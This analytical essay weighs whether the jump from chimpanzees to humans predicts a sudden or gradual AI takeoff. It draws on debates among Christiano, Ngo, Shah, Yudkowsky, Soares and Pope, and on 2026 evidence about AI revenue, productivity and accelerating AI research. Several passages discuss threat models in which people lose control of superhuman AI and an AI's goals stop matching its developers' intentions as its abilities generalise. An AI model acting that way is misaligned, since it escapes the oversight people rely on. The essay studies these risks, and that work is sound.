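Christiano replied in 2018 that natural selection favoured different abilities in chimpanzees from the ones that make humans powerful. A chimpanzee leaves more young by finding food, avoiding danger and dealing with other chimpanzees. Its success depends very little on technology, science or accumulated culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these might not have spread. When conditions changed and selection began to favour such abilities, they could improve quickly.

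Developers, by contrast, will try to make AI useful at every stage. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they have a reason to adopt it early, while the system is still weak. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. He grants that features nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, and he thinks natural selection wasn't improving chimpanzees' ability to make and use technology.

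He also distinguishes individual interests from group interests. Human intelligence helps groups enormously, but a person may gain hardly anything from passing knowledge on. This fits well with Boyd and Richerson's model, in which imitation brings little benefit when few animals have anything worth copying. It also fits the late rise in human numbers, which came long after individuals had begun to benefit from larger brains.

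The separation isn't complete, since some apes and monkeys use tools and learn from one another. Across primates, these habits tend to go with reports of innovation and extracting hidden food, so natural selection probably favoured some of the relevant abilities before humans appeared. Christiano allows for some overlap, and his argument requires only that it was small.

### Why apes have so little culture

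The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He offers three possible reasons and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- Cultural skills aren't very useful until a species has better general and social skills (40 percent).
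- They would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them (45 percent).
- They are too complex for a species with weaker general and social skills to acquire (15 percent).

If culture becomes useful only near the human level, AI might show a similar jump no matter how carefully developers choose what to improve. Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work on accurate copying and suggests that culture may be more useful in larger groups. If culture is too complex for less capable animals, AI might likewise gain an important skill rapidly once it has the prerequisite skills.

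The remaining possibility, that selection didn't favour culture directly, fits Christiano's view best. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and a listener who trusts a speaker risks being deceived. But animals have evolved other forms of cooperation despite similar problems, often by starting among relatives. Ngo finds it hard to see why early forms of culture didn't evolve the same way if they were so useful. Still, he can imagine breeders giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

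Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple and powerful improvement promptly. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and he suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning wouldn't have predicted its value to chimpanzees. Training makes such oversights more likely, because an automatic process shapes most of a neural network and researchers don't understand the details well. Researchers may also reward skills that are easy to measure and hope that other skills develop as a result.

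Such an oversight could matter more as computing power grows. If new ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, more computing power should smooth out the effect of a late discovery. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea found late will produce a larger jump, because researchers can apply it at once on far more powerful computers. Ngo leans towards the second possibility for modern AI but is very uncertain.

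He gave 50 percent to the claim that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent to the claim that developers will continually pursue all such changes to AI. A commenter pointed out that if Christiano's reply needs both claims, and they are independent, it has only a 15 percent chance of being right. Ngo changed his own view only slightly, because the argument addresses a few of the many considerations that affect takeoff.

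Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that Christiano's argument depends on what developers select for, not on whether they are better than natural selection at finding improvements. Even if developers were as short-sighted as natural selection, Shah would expect systems to become more useful smoothly as long as developers kept choosing them for usefulness. He compares this with a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast, thanks to years of related mathematics. Her physics improved steadily throughout, but her algebra improves abruptly because she hadn't been studying it.

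To clarify the dispute, Ngo imagines breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects their progress to be much smoother than human progress was, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a similar jump. The experiment would take far too long to run, but it separates two questions that the human record combines: whether useful abilities have a threshold of their own, and whether natural selection reached them by an indirect route.

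Shah is right that the target matters, but a good target doesn't guarantee smooth progress. In the example of the bird that needs sixty seeds, breeders could select for winter survival from the beginning and still see no benefit until memory was good enough. Unlike natural selection, AI developers can reward partial progress. They can also get some use from a system with gaps by letting people fill them, as Ngo notes, whereas an animal has to survive with the abilities it has.

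### Generality against gradual usefulness

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the reply. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees can't build a nuclear plant because their intelligence isn't general enough. He argued that natural selection could never have trained an animal separately in nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other people turned out to be capable of all three.

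Few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, so Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can greatly widen what a mind can do. This would be true whether or not evolution was selecting for usefulness. He accepts that progress may follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim at generality directly, but thinks Christiano has given no positive reason to expect a smooth curve.

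The handaxe argument overstates what a single brain can do. It took thousands of generations, not one individual, to accumulate the knowledge that led from chipping stone to designing a reactor. But individuals must be able to learn that knowledge, and no chimpanzee has learned nuclear physics. Communication explains much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and some difference in individual ability must explain the rest.

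Christiano expects AI to become general earlier than animals did, when it is still much weaker than humans in other ways. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but he argued that the economy would not have years to adjust, because someone could soon run the same design on a hundred times more computing power. They therefore disagree partly about how much time would pass between the first general system and an overwhelmingly powerful one.

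Yudkowsky also denies that a nearly complete technology has nearly the full effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment. Christiano answers that sudden leaps mostly happen where few people have been working. He attributes much of the leap by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had written the best programs. He expects AI to have trillions of dollars of investment and few easy gains left by the time it can transform the world.

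Christiano thinks AI will overtake human researchers at about the time its contribution to progress equals theirs, rather than long after. He compares this with cultural evolution, which overtook genetic evolution when it became equally fast. Smooth progress can still be extremely fast. If the time needed to double AI's capabilities after that fell from 12 months to 6, then 3, and kept halving, all the doublings would fit within two years.

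Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say when hominin intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He also thought regulation would keep many useful systems from changing the economy, so world output might stay on its usual path until AI became powerful enough to bypass human institutions. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's economic test even if the technology had improved steadily. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought regulation made such growth hard to achieve. They found few other predictions that would distinguish their views in advance.

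### Learning that passes between generations

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to extend rapidly to many new areas, while the methods that kept its goals in line with its developers' intentions will not work in those areas. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and human evolution is one of the main examples people use to support the idea.

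The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the human leap came from overcoming a limit that AI developers have already removed. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn dies with them, and only their genes reliably reach the next generation. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, they no longer depended on genetic change to accumulate knowledge.

Pope estimates how much faster culture can advance than genetic evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second for a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster. A small improvement in communication could therefore preserve a vast amount of learning that was previously lost.

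AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They use most of their computing power to train large models, not to test millions of slightly different designs and delete what each one learns. New models also learn from the written record of human culture. Although developers often train a new model from scratch, they usually give it far more computing power than the previous one, so reusing the earlier training would add relatively little. Pope sees no untapped gain comparable to the one that culture gave humans.

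The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, because a brain update and a generation of selection aren't equivalent units. Culture also began earlier than Pope's contrast suggests, since chimpanzees maintain dozens of local traditions. And although people had passed on knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years before farming, their power over the environment grew rapidly again once farming began. Larger populations and a growing stock of knowledge could explain this second increase, but if so, the first transmission of learning wasn't the only important threshold.

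Pope's argument is strongest against using human evolution as evidence for a sharp left turn. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, which he says could happen if AI sped up AI research, or if it gathered its own data and learned from them much faster than human scientists do. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the start of human culture and easier to study, because developers can test both on existing systems.

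### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's central claim as that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. In the book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably" and describes the human brain as a larger and slightly improved version of the chimpanzee's. Hominin brains changed in small steps, but a huge gap in ability still opened up.

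This puts more weight on size than Yudkowsky did in 2013, when he thought most of the difference lay in algorithms. The supplement suggests that making an AI three or four times larger might be enough to cross a threshold, but also that crossing it might take a new design and a decade of research. By its figures, the largest models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or roughly five fourfold increases in a row. So a fourfold increase can't always be decisive, though it could be for a system already close to a threshold.

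*Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, another part of the supplement, repeats the point that much the same genes produced brains able to make handaxes and nuclear reactors, and takes this as a sign that intelligence has some general structure. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* adds that generality comes in degrees. A person who memorises three routes through a town can follow only those, while one who learns the map can plan new ones. The algorithm that mastered Go could also learn chess and video games, but it couldn't go to a shop to buy milk.

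Degrees of generality make it easier to imagine useful systems between narrow programs and human minds, but they don't rule out thresholds in what those systems achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know which change mattered in humans or how close AI is to an equivalent. They also concede a good part of Pope's argument when they note that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because modern systems have learned from human writing from the start.

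They also suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that fixing these problems could suddenly improve it. Human evolution may still be relevant here, because a system that learns a great deal during a task and then loses it resembles the animals in Pope's argument more than his account of AI training allows. The size of any jump would depend on how much of that learning was new and how much developers already captured through ordinary training.

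Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion no longer depends on a fast takeoff. They say AI would be just as dangerous if it surpassed humans slowly, and that thresholds mainly reduce the time to respond. According to Lawfare's review, their book leaves questions unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

### What each evolutionary explanation would imply

The social, ecological and cultural explanations have different consequences for AI, and so does the possibility that brains grew as a side effect.

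| Explanation | What selection favoured | Shape of returns | Does it carry over to AI? | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Outdoing or cooperating with companions | Steady in a contest with rivals; may level off for cooperation | Only if social skills also solve other problems | Christiano on what selection favoured; Yudkowsky if general ability was a by-product |
| Ecological | Finding and extracting food | Diminishing, with rises when new foods become available | Partly, if better AI opens up new uses | Mostly slow takeoff, with some jumps |
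| Cultural | Learning from others | Thresholded for hard skills, then rising | Only where AI can't yet keep or share what it learns | Slow takeoff if AI is past the threshold, fast if it isn't |
| Side effect | Fertility | Unknown | No | Neither |

If social competition drove brain growth, Yudkowsky's equilibrium argument is much weaker, because hominins could have grown larger brains just to keep up with one another. But if brains that evolved for managing allies and rivals could also learn physics, that would support his claim that a mind can become general without any selection for generality. Evidence that social skill in animals improves other abilities would strengthen this argument, but the lemurs that gained social skills and little else are evidence against it.

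The ecological explanation gives the least support to a single large leap. If each new food brought its own rise in the returns to intelligence, AI might have many thresholds, each at the point where a system becomes reliable enough for a particular job. If the jobs differ widely in difficulty, the total benefit would rise fairly smoothly. But if many depend on the same missing ability, such as remembering what happened last week, they could all become possible at about the same time.

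The cultural explanation best fits the late rise in human power, and the two sides differ most clearly over it. AI systems can already copy skills exactly and learn from much of what people have written, so they may have already crossed the threshold that humans crossed. But human culture grew because people kept adding discoveries that others could use. An AI that learned only from existing human work would have inherited our culture without yet being able to extend it. If AI systems start making discoveries and passing them directly to one another, the speed of takeoff would depend on how much each discovery helps them make the next, which human history doesn't show.

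## The usefulness of intermediate AI systems

An intermediate AI system has some human abilities but can't replace a person at every task. If AI follows the pattern that Yudkowsky sees in chimpanzees and humans, such systems should be worth very little until they come close to the human level, and then their value should rise sharply. If returns are steady, as Christiano expects, these systems should earn more as they improve, and buyers should already be paying a lot for the best ones. By late 2026, companies had been selling general-purpose AI for several years, so there is evidence to compare with both predictions.

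### Animals and tools

An animal has to manage every task its survival and reproduction depend on. Suppose a monkey must find food, avoid predators, keep its place in a group and raise its young, and has a 90 percent chance of managing each. Its chance of managing all four is about 66 percent (0.9⁴). If it can't do one of them at all, it leaves no descendants, however good it is at the others.

AI systems can be useful without being well-rounded, because people can fill the gaps, as Ngo notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A program that drafts contracts is useful to a lawyer even if it can't meet clients. People have long used dogs in the same way. A sheepdog doesn't need to be able to run a farm, because the shepherd does the planning. Chimpanzees have about twice the encephalisation quotient of dogs, yet people bred dogs, not chimpanzees, for work. Dogs' temperament and sense of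 smell matter too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The value of filling gaps follows from simple arithmetic. If a tool does a share *s* of a job in almost no time and a person does the rest, the output from each hour of the person's work is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − *s*)

| Share of the job the tool does | Output per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
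| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human work |

A tool that does a tenth of a job is already useful, so improvements bring benefits from early on. But the largest gains come near full automation. Automating the first half of the job doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. In practice, a shortage of materials or customers would limit these later gains, but they can still be much larger than the early ones.

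### What buyers pay

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In September, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had projected for the largest AI company by then.

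AI's ability also grew faster than most people expected. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the hard mathematics problems in the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and it solved 94 percent by September. If returns to intelligence are steady, revenue should rise with ability, as it did here, but a few figures from a short period aren't enough to tell whether the rate of return changes as ability grows.

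Revenue tends to understate usefulness because buyers usually pay less than a service is worth to them, but some of it comes from firms that are still experimenting and may stop paying. Even so, $100 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold at the human level, below which systems are nearly worthless.

A weaker threshold claim is easier to defend. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, and roughly half of it pays for labour, so the two companies' revenue is only about 0.2 percent of what the world pays people to work. Someone who accepts the chimpanzee analogy could say that we should expect a contribution this small from a system that can't yet do most jobs alone.

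### Little effect on national output

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effects of the AI boom. He finds that building data centres had raised output by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the figure to about 0.6 percent.

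Both figures reflect spending, not what AI does once the data centres are running. Spending the same amount on warehouses and imported shelves would have had much the same effect, even if nobody used them. The usefulness of AI should appear in productivity, which Furman leaves out of the simulation. He calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects on productivity so far and think its recent rise probably has older causes.

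A small effect on national productivity is compatible with a large benefit to those who use AI. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use it lightly or not at all. According to Todd, people used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time for those tasks by 30 percent, it would save 1.7 percent of all working time. Spread over two or three years, that saving is less than 1 percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among the other things that change productivity.

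Slow adoption or the limits of the systems could therefore explain the missing boom. Comparing firms that use AI heavily with their competitors would help distinguish the two. If the heavy users do much better, slow adoption is the main obstacle, and if they gain little, the systems probably lack something important. Either way, the world economy is far from the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

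Investors expect future AI systems to earn far more than present ones. Furman puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, over eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. Some of this spending would have happened without the AI boom, but the rest makes sense only if investors are right. They could expect higher earnings either because they think returns are steady or because they think a threshold is close.

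### Reliability and the need for checking

People can compensate for an AI system's failures only if they know where it fails. If a system fails one time in ten and nobody can predict when, someone has to check every result. Reliability might therefore be a threshold of its own, with AI assisting workers until it is reliable enough to replace them.

A short trial can lead an employer to overestimate how dependable a system is. Suppose a system answers 97 percent of simple questions correctly, and its errors are random. Given five slightly different versions of each question, it gets all five right only about 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵).

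Longer tasks give a system more chances to fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimates the longest tasks a system can complete 50 percent and 80 percent of the time, and the second figure is always much shorter. Todd reports that the 80 percent figure reached three hours in April 2026. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a system at that level would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes or less.

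Under the same assumption, halving the hourly risk doubles the length of task that a system can complete at any given success rate. The same arithmetic applied to the chain of toolmakers, where halving the failure rate doubled the expected life of a skill. So there is no particular level of reliability at which long tasks suddenly become possible.

A threshold can still appear in the payoff. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking an AI system's attempt takes 12 minutes, and a person has to redo each failed attempt from the beginning. If nobody checks, each error takes 21 hours to fix. The table gives the average human time per task.

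| Success rate | With checking | Without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 minutes | 630 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 126 minutes |
| 99% | 12.6 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12.1 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Up to a success rate of 99 percent, the employer should check everything. The system saves more time as it improves, but the savings level off because checking always takes 12 minutes. Above 99 percent, the employer should stop checking, and the person who did it is no longer needed. Human time then falls almost tenfold as the success rate rises from 99 to 99.9 percent. Even in this example, however, the system already saves nearly four-fifths of the original hour before it reaches the threshold.

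The threshold of reliability that makes an AI system useful differs from job to job. A mistake in a product description does less harm than a mistake in a prescription, and a sum is easier to check than a legal argument. If AI systems cross these thresholds at different times, their total value will rise fairly smoothly. But if one weakness, such as poor vision, caused most of the errors in many jobs, a single advance could make AI reliable enough for all of them at once.

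### Faster AI research

AI research matters most for takeoff because systems that are useful for it can help build their successors. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

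METR's estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

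Whether progress looks gradual or sudden also depends on which models are in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress across Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump at a model called Mythos, with no other change of pace. When the company's unreleased models are included, the same period looks like a steeper slope. Hominin fossils similarly fill in the gap between living apes and humans.

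If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both research work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that treats the two as equally important, the pace of improvement is proportional to:

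√(research work × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the pace with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much research work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Under the formula for filling gaps, a tool that does 90 percent of the work brings a tenfold gain. Intermediate systems would then be extremely useful in AI research while people still did a tenth of the work.

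### Designing experiments and choosing problems

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can take over one of the harder parts of research, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A model made these decisions in each of eight AI research problems, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

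The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, but the quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. One likely reason is that results improve slowly late in a project. Suppose an expert scores 98 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that scores 100 after 20 hours is only 2 points ahead at that stage, but it counts as twice as efficient because it matched the expert's final score in half the time. As with tests of animals, the choice of measure can make steady improvement look like a jump.

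Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by using an AI model to classify 540 of the models' submissions. They found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so these problems may not have needed new ideas. The tests also gave models a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

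Models seem weaker at deciding what to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. A leading model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

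*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the research people went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions of that research, but their concrete approaches fell far behind. This method penalises good ideas that no human had, so it is weaker evidence than the other two. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early tests.

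### A threshold at full automation

Present AI systems are useful, which counts against the chimpanzee analogy as a prediction about the value of intermediate systems. There could still be a threshold later, when AI can do all of AI research. No one has yet run AI research without people, so the evidence about such a threshold comes from theoretical models and partial automation.

Those who expect a gradual transition can point out that AI sped up research well before it could do all of it. People's share of the work can keep shrinking, with a benefit at each stage. Experiments also need computing power, which limits how much research speeds up when AI takes over the remaining human work. In Cotra's simple model, going from 90 to 99 percent automation multiplies research work by ten but the pace of improvement in algorithms by only about three (√10). If research work and computing power are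 poorer substitutes than the model assumes, the gain would be smaller.

The argument for a threshold is that the need for people may be keeping AI progress from sustaining itself. In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, a tiny change separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows. Similarly, in an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, which Jaffe and Sherburn use, progress in algorithms becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on an index of AI ability raises research effort by more than about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at about 9 percent but left out the gain from better-designed experiments.

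Jaffe and Sherburn added that gain and found that if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Systems could therefore improve smoothly until full automation and then cause much faster growth. This result assumes that efficiency keeps rising as fast in large-scale research as it has on eight small problems, and that AI becomes equally good at choosing what to study.

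Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's computing power has also been growing, and a process that needs ever more of it isn't self-sustaining in the sense of this model. A better test would be to observe a developer whose computing power stayed fixed. AI research would have crossed the threshold if that developer's progress kept accelerating, but not if it slowed as ideas became harder to find.
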